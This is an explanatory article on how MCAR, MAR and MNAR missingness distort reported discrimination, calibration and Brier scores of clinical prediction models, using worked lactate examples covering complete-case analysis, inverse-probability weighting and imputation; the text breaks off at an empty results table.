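# Evaluating clinical prediction models with missing data: how missingness changes reported performance

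## Prediction models, performance measures and the three kinds of missing data

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of a condition or event, called the outcome. The estimate is based on predictors, which are facts about the patient such as age, symptoms, blood pressure and laboratory results. Moons, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, distinguish diagnostic models, which concern a disorder the patient may already have, such as a deep vein thrombosis, from prognostic models, which concern something that may happen later, such as death after heart surgery. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19.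 They add that very few models reach routine practice, partly because many have not been tested fairly on the right patients.

Gaps in medical records make prediction models harder to test. A laboratory may lose a sample, a doctor may see no reason to order a test, or a patient may be unable to say which drugs she takes. Whoever evaluates the model then has to leave those patients out, fill in the missing values, or use a model that can work without them. The reported accuracy depends on that choice and on why the values were missing.

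The traditional form of a prediction model is logistic regression:

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₚXₚ)))

Y is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise, the X's are the predictors, and the b's are weights that researchers estimate from data. If any X is missing, the weighted sum can't be calculated, so the formula gives no probability. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function but still return a probability.

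### Development, validation and deployment

At development, researchers fit the model to patients whose predictors and outcomes they know. At validation, they apply the finished model to patients whose outcomes they also know, and compare its predictions with those outcomes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) stresses that validation uses the model as originally specified, without refitting it. At deployment, clinicians use the model on new patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

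Predictor values go missing during model development, validation and clinical use. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, observe that researchers often handle missing values differently in development and validation, and that both approaches can differ from the one used in the clinic.

Reported performance is the accuracy figure that a study publishes, however the researchers obtained it. One kind, apparent performance, is accuracy on the same data used to fit the model. It deserves little trust because it tends to be too high, since a model with many predictors and few patients fits chance patterns in the sample along with real ones. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 trauma patients of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a model with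 four real predictors and ten noise variables. A model built on all the data had an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks patients, defined below) of 0.815. In the small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average well above 0.815. In the largest samples, this excess almost disappeared.

Researchers can better estimate a model's performance on new patients in two ways. Internal validation estimates it for the same population, for instance by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data, refits the model on the rest and scores it on the part held back. External validation uses different data, often from another hospital or period. Performance usually drops in validation. In a 2026 review, *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture*, the AUC in the training data exceeded the validated AUC by an average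 of 0.052 across twelve comparisons. The median gap was only 0.023 and the largest was 0.240, so a few badly overfitted models account for much of the average.

External validation guards against overfitting but does not address missing values in the validation data, which can also distort reported performance.

### How studies measure performance

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through 32 performance measures using a single example, ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The validation data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one.

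A doctor who has to choose between two kinds of operation needs a threshold. At the commonly recommended 10%, ADNEX put 578 women in the high-risk group, 414 of them with cancer (true positives) and 164 without (false positives). Of the 316 women in the low-risk group, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives) and 20 had cancer (false negatives). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model places above the threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it places below:

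Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 414 / 434 = 0.954

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 296 / 460 = 0.643

Both change as soon as someone moves the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, avoids the choice. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold, and for an outcome with two values the area beneath it equals a simple proportion, also known as the c statistic:

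AUC = (pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk) / (all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without)

Suppose a model gives risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients with a disease, and 0.4 and 0.1 to two without it. There are four ways to pair a patient who has the disease with one who doesn't. The model gives the higher risk to the patient with the disease in three of them, so its AUC is 0.75. Random ordering gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

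Because the AUC uses only the order of the predictions, it is blind to their size. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC where it is, even though no woman would then come anywhere near the threshold for advanced surgery. The Brier score does react to size. It is the average squared distance between the predicted risk p and the outcome y:

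Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the four patients above, the Brier score is (0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.175. Lower is better and 0 is perfect, but what counts as a good score depends on how common the outcome is. A model that gives everybody the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. A low Brier score for a rare outcome may therefore be little better than the score from giving everybody the average risk.

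Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk will have the outcome. Two numbers summarise calibration, and both come from fitting a small logistic model to the validation data. The log odds of a predicted risk p is logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

- The calibration intercept, or calibration-in-the-large, is the a in logit P(Y = 1) = a + logit(p). It should be 0, and a positive value means that the predictions are too low on average. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which multiplies the odds by 2.25, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a corrected risk of about 20%.
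- The calibration slope is the b in logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p). It should be 1. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, predictions of 12% and 88% should have been 27% and 73%. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to right.

A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, and this happens in published validations. Riley and colleagues tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The AUC was 0.81 and the intercept 0.019, so the model ranked patients well and got the total number of deaths nearly right. But the slope was 0.72, and the model overestimated risk when its predictions were above about 20%. The Brier score was 0.059, which is low, but about 6% of the patients in the development data had died, and predicting a 6% risk for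 everyone in a group like that would score about 0.058.

*Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, a 2023 validation of the violence prediction tool OxMIV, found respectable discrimination (AUC 0.75) but poor calibration (intercept 2.00). The tool predicted fewer than a fifth of the events that occurred, because the outcome was far more common in the new patients (11%) than in the development sample (1%).

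Correcting one performance measure can also change others. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX to the validation data, the AUC stayed at 0.911 and the Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118. At the same 10% threshold, sensitivity rose to 0.984 while specificity fell from 0.643 to 0.415. Anyone asking how missing data change a model's "accuracy" therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

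### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

For a given predictor and patient, let R = 1 if the value is recorded and R = 0 if it is missing. With several predictors, R is a string of ones and zeros called the patient's observation pattern. The process that produces R is the missingness mechanism. Statisticians describe it by P(R | X, Y), the probability of each pattern given all the predictor values X, recorded or missing, and the outcome Y. They sort mechanisms into three kinds according to which of these values the probability depends on.

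Take blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen and which emergency doctors use to judge how sick a patient is.

Data are **missing completely at random (MCAR)** when P(R | X, Y) = P(R). For example, if the laboratory accidentally drops one tube in twenty, every patient has the same 95% chance of a recorded lactate, whatever their age, lactate level or outcome.

**Missing at random (MAR)** means that P(R | X, Y) = P(R | the observed parts of X and Y). The department measures lactate in 90% of patients over 65 and in 30% of younger ones, and records age on every chart. The recorded lactates overrepresent older patients, but within an age group, the patients with a result are representative of all patients in that group.

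Data are **missing not at random (MNAR)** when P(R | X, Y) depends on unobserved values even after accounting for the observed data. For example, a doctor orders a lactate test because the patient looks grey and clammy, but doesn't record the patient's appearance. Such patients tend to have high lactate, so even among patients of the same age with the same outcome, high values are more likely to be recorded than normal ones.

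"Missing at random" is an unfortunate name, since an age rule is not haphazard. The term goes back to *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. The full set of three categories came later. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's paper does not mention MCAR and pairs "missing at random" with a separate condition, that the observed data are "observed at random".

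Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians had been using MAR in two senses. Rubin's definition requires the condition to hold only for the pattern of missing values that occurred in the sample ("realised" MAR). Most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred ("everywhere" MAR). This difference led two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, to disagree about a data set in which a variable could have been missing but happened to be complete. Heitjan called the data MAR because the variable had no missing values. Diggle did not, because the chance of recording the variable depended on its value. The everywhere sense is the useful one for prediction, because future patients will have patterns of missing values that did not occur in the sample.

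### The label depends on what is known

In the earlier example, a doctor orders a lactate for patients who look ill. If the hospital introduces a form on which the triage nurse scores each patient's appearance from 1 to 5, and the doctor's decision depends on nothing else, the mechanism changes from MNAR to MAR. The doctor behaves exactly as before, but the data now include what drives the ordering. Whether a mechanism is MAR or MNAR therefore depends on which variables are recorded as well as on the process that causes values to be missing.

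This matters most for the outcome, which is available at validation but not at deployment. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) describes, for example, a model that predicts severe brain injury after an accident partly from the patient's use of anticoagulants (drugs that slow blood clotting). An injured patient may be unable to report her medication.

Suppose 40% of injured patients and 90% of uninjured patients can report their drugs, whether or not they take anticoagulants. If the test set records who was injured, the data are MAR, because R does not depend on the missing value among patients with the same outcome.

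Now remove the outcome, as at the bedside. Say 30% of anticoagulant users turn out to be injured, against 10% of non-users. Then

P(R = 1 | user) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75

P(R = 1 | non-user) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85

The chance of an answer now depends on the answer itself, so the data are MNAR. The same happens whenever R depends on the outcome and the outcome depends on the missing predictor, as it does for any useful predictor.

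Two papers from 2026 use the labels "MAR" and "MNAR" differently. Mertens (2026), in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels*, simulates missingness that depends on the outcome and on a fully recorded covariate. He calls it MAR because every outcome is available when the researcher fits the model, and he keeps a separate label for missingness that depends on the covariate alone. Catoire and colleagues classify this kind of outcome-dependent mechanism as MNAR because they also require the MAR condition to hold for patients whose outcome is missing. They split MAR for predictors into one version for when the outcome is observed and another for when it is not. Neither paper is wrong, but a reader who compares their results by label will be comparing different missingness mechanisms.

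In a prognostic data set, a patient's later death cannot cause a predictor value to be missing at baseline. Something like the severity of the illness usually links the two, because it affects both which tests the doctor orders and the patient's chances of survival. Recording the death captures part of that severity but rarely all of it, so the missing values may well remain MNAR even when every outcome is recorded.

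### What the data can reveal about the mechanism

The observed data alone cannot establish whether a mechanism is MAR or MNAR. Suppose a hospital has records of only age, outcome and lactate for 1,000 patients of the same age and with the same outcome. If it measured lactate in 600 of them and found it high in 180, the records fit two possibilities equally well. Lactate may be high in about 30% of the other 400 too, as expected under MAR, or in a quite different proportion, as can happen under MNAR.

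| Lactate | Recorded | Missing, story A | Missing, story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 120 | 20 |
| Normal | 420 | 280 | 380 |
| Chance of a record if high | | 180/300 = 60% | 180/200 = 90% |
| Chance of a record if normal | | 420/700 = 60% | 420/800 = 52.5% |

The gaps are MAR under story A but MNAR under story B, where doctors were much more likely to test patients whose lactate was high. The two stories differ only in the missing values, so the available data cannot show which is true. More patients would not help because, as Catoire and colleagues note, no record contains both a predictor's value and an indicator that the value is missing.

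MCAR is a stronger claim, and the data can contradict it. The usual check takes patients with and without a recorded value and compares them on every other variable in the record. If patients with a lactate measurement are on average ten years older than those without one, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the missing values are not MCAR. Formal tests make this comparison across all variables and patterns of missing values at once and give a single p-value.

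A rejection rules out MCAR but not MAR or MNAR. Failing to reject MCAR does not establish it, because a small study may lack the power to detect a real difference. In story B, there is no difference to detect at any sample size, because whether lactate is missing depends only on its value and the patients are alike in every recorded respect.

Moons and colleagues say that medical data are seldom MCAR. They ask researchers to compare participants with and without missing values so that readers can judge whether MAR is reasonable. This comparison is worth publishing because it shows which recorded variables are associated with missingness, but it cannot confirm MAR. The OxMIV researchers described their missingness as "consistent with missing at random", but it was also consistent with MNAR.

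Better evidence has to come from outside the data set. Researchers can ask doctors when and why they order the test, or obtain the missing value for a sample of patients, for instance by running the assay on stored blood. Without such evidence, MAR is an assumption that researchers should justify on clinical grounds.

### Parameters and performance are different targets

Rubin devised his conditions to establish when an analyst can safely ignore the missingness mechanism while drawing inferences about a parameter, such as the weight b₁ that links lactate to death. A performance figure, by contrast, measures how well the predictions match the outcomes, averaged over a group of patients. It depends on who is in the group and on what the model receives when a predictor is missing.

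A reported performance figure can mislead even when data are missing completely at random (MCAR). Suppose a laboratory loses 40% of lactate samples purely by accident, and a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on patients with a lactate measurement and 0.16 on patients for whom the hospital's software substitutes an average value. A study restricted to patients with complete records would report 0.12. The weights are unbiased, and 0.12 correctly describes the model's performance when lactate is always available. On the ward, the score would be 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.136.

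An MNAR label on a data set also does not prove that the reported AUC is wrong. Tsvetanova and colleagues note that accurate predictions do not always require unbiased parameters, and Catoire and colleagues describe MAR as sufficient but not necessary for consistent prediction in a correctly specified model.

The labels also describe one data set at a time, whereas people want to use a performance figure from one data set to judge how the model will perform in another. Blood test results may be MCAR in a research cohort where nurses drew blood from everyone and a few tubes broke, but MNAR in the emergency department that later adopts the model, where a doctor decides which patients need the test by looking at them.

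## Leaving out patients with incomplete records

Complete-case analysis drops every patient who has a missing value and scores the model on the rest. It is the easiest way to validate a model on data with missing values. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, call it perhaps the most common approach to missing data in epidemiology.

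Leaving out patients with incomplete records can remove many patients even when no single variable has many gaps. If a model has ten predictors and each is missing for a random 5% of patients, independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of patients have a complete record. Spratt, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Strategies for Multiple Imputation in Longitudinal Studies*, studied wheezing in a cohort of 13,983 English children. They knew the sex of every child, whether the mother smoked in pregnancy for 94%, and whether she had asthma for 88%, but they had the outcome for only 60%. All four were available for 57% of the children. The mothers of these children were also less likely to have smoked in pregnancy (15.4%, against 19.9% for all children whose mothers answered the question).

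### What a complete-case figure measures

Let R = 1 now mean that a patient's whole record is complete, and write π(x, y) for P(R = 1 | X = x, Y = y), the chance of a complete record for a patient with predictors x and outcome y. A complete-case validation measures performance in the distribution

P(X, Y | R = 1) = P(X, Y) × π(X, Y) / P(R = 1)

whereas the performance of the model on all patients depends on P(X, Y). The two agree when π is constant, which is MCAR. For other mechanisms it helps to split the distribution in two ways:

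P(X | Y, R = 1) = P(X | Y) × π(X, Y) / P(R = 1 | Y)

P(Y | X, R = 1) = P(Y | X) × π(X, Y) / P(R = 1 | X)

Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC come from the first line, because they depend on the predictions for patients who had the outcome and for those who did not. If π depends only on Y, the last fraction in that line equals 1 and all three are unchanged. Calibration comes from the second line, because it concerns how often the outcome occurs among patients with given predictors. If π depends only on X, the last fraction in that line equals 1 and a perfectly calibrated model still looks perfectly calibrated. The Brier score depends on the whole of P(X, Y), so it can change under either condition.

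*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves both results for a model that is moved between settings with different patients, such as a general practice and a hospital. Dropping incomplete records changes the mix of patients in the same mathematical sense. The calibration result holds only for a perfectly calibrated model. If a model is wrong about some kinds of patient and right about others, its average error changes with the mix.

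### One model and four kinds of gap

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 emergency patients, a model predicts death from lactate alone. Lactate is high in 300 patients, of whom 120 die, and low in 700, of whom 70 die. The model gives a risk of 40% to the first group and 10% to the second, so its calibration is perfect. With a threshold of, say, 20%, sensitivity is 120/190 = 0.63 and specificity is 630/810 = 0.78. Because the model gives only two different predictions, many pairs of a patient who died and a patient who survived have the same predicted risk. The AUC conventionally counts each of these ties as half a correct ordering, which makes it the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.70.

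Now suppose that some lactate results go missing, and that researchers drop the patients concerned. Here are four ways it could happen.

- (a) The laboratory loses half of all samples by accident (MCAR).
- (b) The laboratory's software passes on every high result but only half of the low ones (MNAR, since the gap depends on the lactate value itself).
- (c) Auditors compile the data from paper charts. They track down the lactate of every patient who died, but of only half of the survivors (MAR, since the outcome is on file for everyone).
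- (d) A registry clerk who knows how each patient fared deletes results that look like mistakes: half of the high values in survivors and half of the low values in patients who died (MNAR).

| Version | Patients lost | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Deaths, high lactate | Deaths, low lactate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 40% | 10% | 0.135 |
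| (a) MCAR | 50% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 40% | 10% | 0.135 |
| (b) MNAR | 35% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 40% | 10% | 0.159 |
| (c) MAR | 40.5% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 57% | 18% | 0.197 |
| (d) MNAR | 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 57% | 5% | 0.105 |

The random loss in (a) reduces only precision. With 95 deaths instead of 190, the standard error of the sensitivity rises from 0.035 to 0.049.

In (b), calibration stays perfect, as the second formula implies. Patients with low lactate are now scarcer among both the dead and the survivors, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The AUC barely changes, from 0.7047 to 0.7053, but only because these two changes happen to cancel. If the software held back 90% of the low results instead of half, the AUC would drop to 0.60 and calibration would still be perfect. Selection on predictors can also raise the AUC. In a simulation in *The estimation and use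 of predictions for the assessment of model performance* (Wood, Royston and White, 2015), the AUC was 0.789 in complete cases and 0.744 in the full data.

Version (c) has the opposite effect. Discrimination doesn't change, but 120 of the 210 remaining patients with high lactate died (57%), whereas the model predicted 40%. The calibration intercept is ln 2 = 0.69. A reader would conclude that the model badly underestimates risk, but the gap arises because the auditors removed half of the survivors.

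The clerk in (d) removes the fewest patients but inflates the model's apparent performance the most. All of the deleted results belong to patients the model had ranked wrongly, either survivors with high lactate or patients with low lactate who died. The AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and the Brier score improves from 0.135 to 0.105. The calibration slope of 1.77 would suggest that the model's predictions should be more extreme.

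### The label and the share lost are poor guides

Whether the data are MAR or MNAR is a poor guide to the damage. Versions (b) and (d) are both MNAR, but (b) leaves calibration intact while (d) distorts every measure, and the MAR gaps in (c) harm calibration more than the MNAR gaps in (b). The share of patients lost is also a poor guide, since losing half of them did no harm in (a) and losing an eighth did a great deal of harm in (d). Predicting the damage requires knowing whether π depends on the predictors, the outcome or both, and which measure the study reports.

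Moons and colleagues are stricter in their checklist for reviewers. They accept complete-case performance as unbiased only if the omitted patients are a completely random subset. This rule is a sensible default for a study that reports several measures, but it is too strict for any single measure, because the AUC in (c) and the calibration in (b) are both correct.

*Federated Learning with Incomplete Data* (Vazquez, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that analysing only complete records gives consistent regression coefficients if, given the predictors, the chance of a record being complete does not depend on the outcome. This holds whether the data are classed as MCAR, MAR or MNAR. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of teenagers who skip a question about cannabis because they use it. The answers are MNAR, but a complete-case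 estimate of the link between cannabis use and later depression can still be unbiased, while standard imputation would introduce bias because it assumes MAR.

The conditions are even looser for logistic regression. Bartlett and colleagues show that the odds ratio for a predictor is unchanged when π depends only on the outcome, and even when π depends on both predictor and outcome, provided that π(x, y) is a product s(x) × t(y). In the lactate example, the odds of death are 6 times as high with high lactate as with low. The ratio is still 6 in versions (a), (b) and (c), but 24 in (d).

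These theorems do not show that performance estimates are correct. Suppose the laboratory's software withholds half of the low results and the auditors, independently, miss half of the survivors. Then π is a product and the odds ratio is still 6, so the coefficient is correct. But discrimination and calibration are both wrong, because sensitivity is 0.77 instead of 0.63, and 57% of the remaining patients with high lactate died instead of 40%.

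Published simulations also suggest that the share of missing values is a weak guide to how much bias comes from leaving out incomplete records. In *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (2024), complete-case analysis gave more biased results than imputation when as little as 5% of values were missing in a single predictor. However, *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* reports very small bias in an odds ratio even at very high levels of missing data, as long as the outcome had only a weak influence on who was observed.

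The share of patients lost limits how wrong the reported AUC can be. In (d), 35 patients who died and 90 who survived have no lactate result. If all 35 had high lactate and all 90 had low, the AUC in the full data would be 0.85. In the reverse case it would be 0.70, the true value here. For (c), with 405 survivors missing, the same calculation gives a range from 0.51 to 0.76. Researchers seldom calculate such bounds, although for a simple model they require no assumptions about why results are missing. Even the 12.5% loss in (d) leaves a range of 0.15, wide enough to include both a mediocre model and a good one.

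### Why hospital records tend to depend on both

Hospital records probably seldom meet the conditions that protect against bias. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic. Anaesthetists grade a patient's general health on a scale where class 1 means healthy and class 4 means severe, life-threatening disease. Class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders, so a study that requires plenty of data selects sicker patients.

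If the model's predictors captured all of that sickness, π would depend only on X and calibration would be unaffected, but they rarely do. For example, a doctor may order a lactate test because a patient looks grey and clammy, a sign of severity that the model doesn't include. Among patients with identical predictors, those who go on to die are then more likely to have had the test, so π also depends on the outcome. Hughes and colleagues' remedy for a regression is to include the variable that influences whether data are missing, but someone validating a finished model can't do that because its predictors are already fixed.

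Leaving out incomplete records can also change the AUC when the outcome is a cut-off on a scale, as many are. Kidney injury, for example, may be defined by a rise in creatinine. If the chance of a complete record depends on how large the rise is, and not just on which side of the cut-off it falls, the patients who remain in each outcome group are no longer typical of that group.

Researchers can check for some of this by fitting a logistic model that predicts R from the patient's outcome and the fully recorded predictors, as Bartlett and colleagues suggest. They did so for 16,327 British flight crew, 643 of whom had no recorded body mass index. Missingness was related to age, sex, flying hours and type of route, but not to death after adjustment for the other variables, so they judged it plausible that missingness depended on the predictors alone.

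They also warn that such a check is never definitive, and version (b) of the lactate example shows one reason. In that version, whether a lactate result is missing depends only on the patient's lactate level. But 82% of the patients who died have a result, against 61% of the survivors, so missingness appears to depend on the outcome. Nobody can adjust for lactate to correct this, because it is unknown in the patients who have no result.

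### Weighting the patients who remain

Inverse-probability weighting is meant to correct a complete-case analysis without filling in any values. It uses only the complete records but counts each one 1/π times, where π is the probability that such a patient's record is complete, so that each also represents similar patients with incomplete records. In the earlier example, where a department tests 90% of patients over 65 and 30% of younger ones, each older patient with a result counts as 1.11 patients and each younger one as 3.33.

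Weighted sensitivity and specificity are ratios of summed weights instead of ratios of counts. For the AUC, each pair gets the product of its two weights:

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ I(Sᵢ > Sⱼ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ

Here i indexes the complete records of patients with the outcome, and j indexes those of patients without it. S is the predicted risk, and w = 1/π. I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true, ½ for a tie, and 0 otherwise.

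Weighting restores the original table in version (c). All 190 patients who died have a lactate result, so each gets a weight of 1. Only 405 of the 810 survivors have one, so each of those 405 gets a weight of 2. The 90 with high lactate then count as 180, and the 315 with low lactate count as 630. The observed risk returns to 40% for high lactate and 10% for low lactate, and the Brier score returns to 0.135.

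Weighting is most reliable when researchers themselves decided who would have the test, because the selection probabilities are then known. Pal Choudhury, Chaturvedi and Chatterjee (2017), in *Evaluating discriminatory accuracy of models using partial risk-scores in two-phase studies*, consider cohorts in which an expensive blood marker is measured only in a subsample, often chosen partly by who developed the disease. In simulated cohorts of 50,000 people, the weighted AUC had very little bias. However, it wastes information because it ignores everything else on file about people outside the subsample. Their alternative uses the part of the risk score that is available for everyone, and estimates the missing comparisons from people with similar partial scores.

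In routine records π is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it, usually with a logistic model for R. If that model is wrong, weighting may not remove the bias, as *Logistic regression with missing responses and predictors* (2023) points out. For studies across several hospitals, Vazquez and colleagues propose a method that partly protects against this problem. Each hospital shares its weighting model, and the combined weights work if at least one of the candidate models is correct for each site. But all of the candidates have to be built from recorded data, and weighting can't represent a kind of patient who never has a complete record.

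Weighting fails in version (d) because the correct weights can't be estimated from the file. They are 1 for deaths with high lactate and survivors with low lactate, and 2 for deaths with low lactate and survivors with high lactate. To estimate them, a researcher would have to know how many of the 125 patients without a result had high lactate. The file shows only that 155 of the 190 patients who died and 720 of the 810 survivors have a result, which gives weights of 1.23 for deaths and 1.13 for survivors. These weights restore the correct totals of deaths and survivors, but they don't vary with lactate within either group, so the AUC stays at 0.82. Calibration gets slightly worse, because the observed risk for patients with high lactate rises from 57% to 59%.

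An identical file could have come from a hospital where the missing data depended only on the outcome, and 0.82 would be correct for that hospital. Distinguishing between the two cases would require evidence from outside the file.

Weighting can also make a correct estimate wrong. In version (b), a researcher sees results for 82% of deaths and 61% of survivors, and might reasonably weight by outcome. The observed risk then falls from a correct 40% to 33% for high lactate, and from 10% to 8% for low lactate. For coefficients, Vazquez and colleagues give the rule that the outcome must stay out of the weighting model when a predictor is missing and π does not depend on the outcome. It is hard to know when this rule applies, because that again depends on the missing values.

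### If the model will only be used on complete records

Performance in all patients, the target so far, is arguably the wrong target if the hospital's software cannot calculate a risk without a lactate result. The model then scores only patients who have that result, so the relevant population is P(X, Y | R = 1). *Validity of Complete Case Analysis Depends on the Target Population* (2024) makes a related argument about treatment effects. In its simulations, complete-case analysis was unbiased when only people outside the target population had missing data, except when missingness was associated with the outcome.

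The argument works for version (b). If the laboratory's software also withholds half of the low results from doctors, then 0.77 and 0.64 are the right sensitivity and specificity for the patients the model will score. The argument fails for (c) and (d) because the auditors and the clerk acted after they knew who had died, and no doctor using the model will face that selection of patients. The argument holds only if the records were already complete when the prediction was made, and for the same reasons that records will be complete in future use.

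The right group of patients for evaluation also depends on what a hospital means when it says it won't use the model with missing data. If staff will measure lactate in everyone first, the target is all patients, and a complete-case figure can be wrong in any of the ways above. The recommendation of Tsvetanova and colleagues fits this reading. They advise multiple imputation of missing values at development and validation for a model that will be deployed without missing data. If staff will instead use the model only when a result happens to be on file, the complete cases are the right group.

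Adopting a model that needs lactate gives a hospital a reason to order more lactate tests, so it can gradually move from one practice to the other. If the laboratory in (b) starts to pass on every result, sensitivity falls from 0.77 to 0.63 and specificity rises from 0.64 to 0.78, even though the model and the patients arriving at the hospital have not changed.

Even where the defence holds, the figure leaves out patients the model cannot score. In (b), these include 35 of the 190 patients who die. The model flags 77% of deaths among patients with a result, but only 63% of all deaths in the department.

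The patients left out are also unrepresentative of the whole group. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common data filters, one at a time, to four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre, requiring a medication record kept 33% of patients, and requiring six years of observation kept 18%. There, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. Race was unknown for 36% of the centre's patients, which makes this comparison less certain, and the researchers did not test how the filters change a model's accuracy. They recommend publishing the size of each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering, so that readers can judge to whom the results apply.

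## Filling in missing values in the test data

Imputation replaces each missing value with an estimate, so the model can predict risk for every patient in the test data and none has to be excluded. Some predictions then rely on estimates instead of measurements. The meaning of the resulting performance figure depends on how researchers made those estimates, and above all on whether they used the patients' outcomes.

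### Mean, regression and multiple imputation

Take version (a) of the lactate example, in which the laboratory accidentally loses half of all samples. Of the 1,000 emergency patients, 500 have a result. It is high in 150, of whom 60 die, and low in 350, of whom 35 die. The other 500 have no result, and 95 of them die. With lactate coded as 1 for high and 0 for low, the model is

logit(p) = −2.20 + 1.79 × lactate

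which gives the same risks as before, 40% and 10%.

Mean imputation replaces each missing value with the average of the recorded values. Here the average is 150/500 = 0.3, which the formula converts into a risk of 16%. All 500 patients without a result get the same 16%, so the model cannot rank them against each other.

Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other variables. Researchers fit a regression for lactate to the patients who have a recorded result, then use it to fill in lactate for the rest. Suppose half of the patients over 65 have high lactate, but only 15% of younger ones do. An older patient without a result then gets a lactate of 0.5 and a risk of 21%, and a younger one gets 0.15 and a risk of 13%. Mean and regression imputation are both deterministic, meaning that a patient with given characteristics always gets the same value.

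Multiple imputation draws values at random instead. An older patient would get high lactate in about half the draws and low lactate in the rest. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fit an imputation model to the patients whose value is known. The software also varies the coefficients of this model at random, within their margin of error.
2. Draw a value for every gap, which produces one completed data set.
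3. Repeat the drawing M times, often 5 to 50.
4. Calculate the performance measure separately in each completed data set.
5. Pool the M results.

When several predictors have missing values, most software uses chained equations. It starts with rough guesses, then re-imputes each predictor in turn from all the others, repeating the cycle until the values settle. A common variant, predictive mean matching, replaces a missing value with one recorded for another patient for whom the imputation model gives a similar prediction, so that no patient gets an impossible value.

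The pooling step follows Rubin's rules. If Qₘ is the estimate from data set m and Uₘ is its squared standard error, then

pooled estimate = (1/M) Σ Qₘ

total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where W is the average of the Uₘ and B is the variance of the Qₘ around their mean. Suppose five data sets give AUCs of 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, each with a standard error of 0.02. The pooled AUC is 0.70. W is 0.0004 and B is 0.00025, so the total variance is 0.0007 and the standard error is 0.026. The increase from 0.020 to 0.026 is the price of not knowing the missing values. Some measures need a transformation before pooling, and a calibration plot cannot be pooled at all. For plots, Wood and colleagues advise showing one for each data set or laying them over each other.

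### Ideal and pragmatic performance

Wood and colleagues distinguish two quantities that an evaluation might estimate when predictors are missing. Ideal performance is how well the model predicts when every patient has a value for every predictor. Pragmatic performance is how well it predicts when some patients have missing values and those values are handled as they would be in clinical use.

Two validations of British models for cardiovascular risk illustrate the difference between pragmatic and ideal performance. The developers of QRISK intended doctors to replace a missing value with a reference value for the patient's age and sex. A 2009 validation did the same, so it estimated pragmatic performance. A 2010 validation of the successor, QRISK2, used multiple imputation. Doctors could not impute values in the same way, because they would need to know whether the patient later had a heart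 attack or stroke, so this validation estimated ideal performance.

The table shows the calculated results of each method for the lactate example, using the same 20% threshold as before and assuming many random draws.

| How the 500 gaps are filled | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
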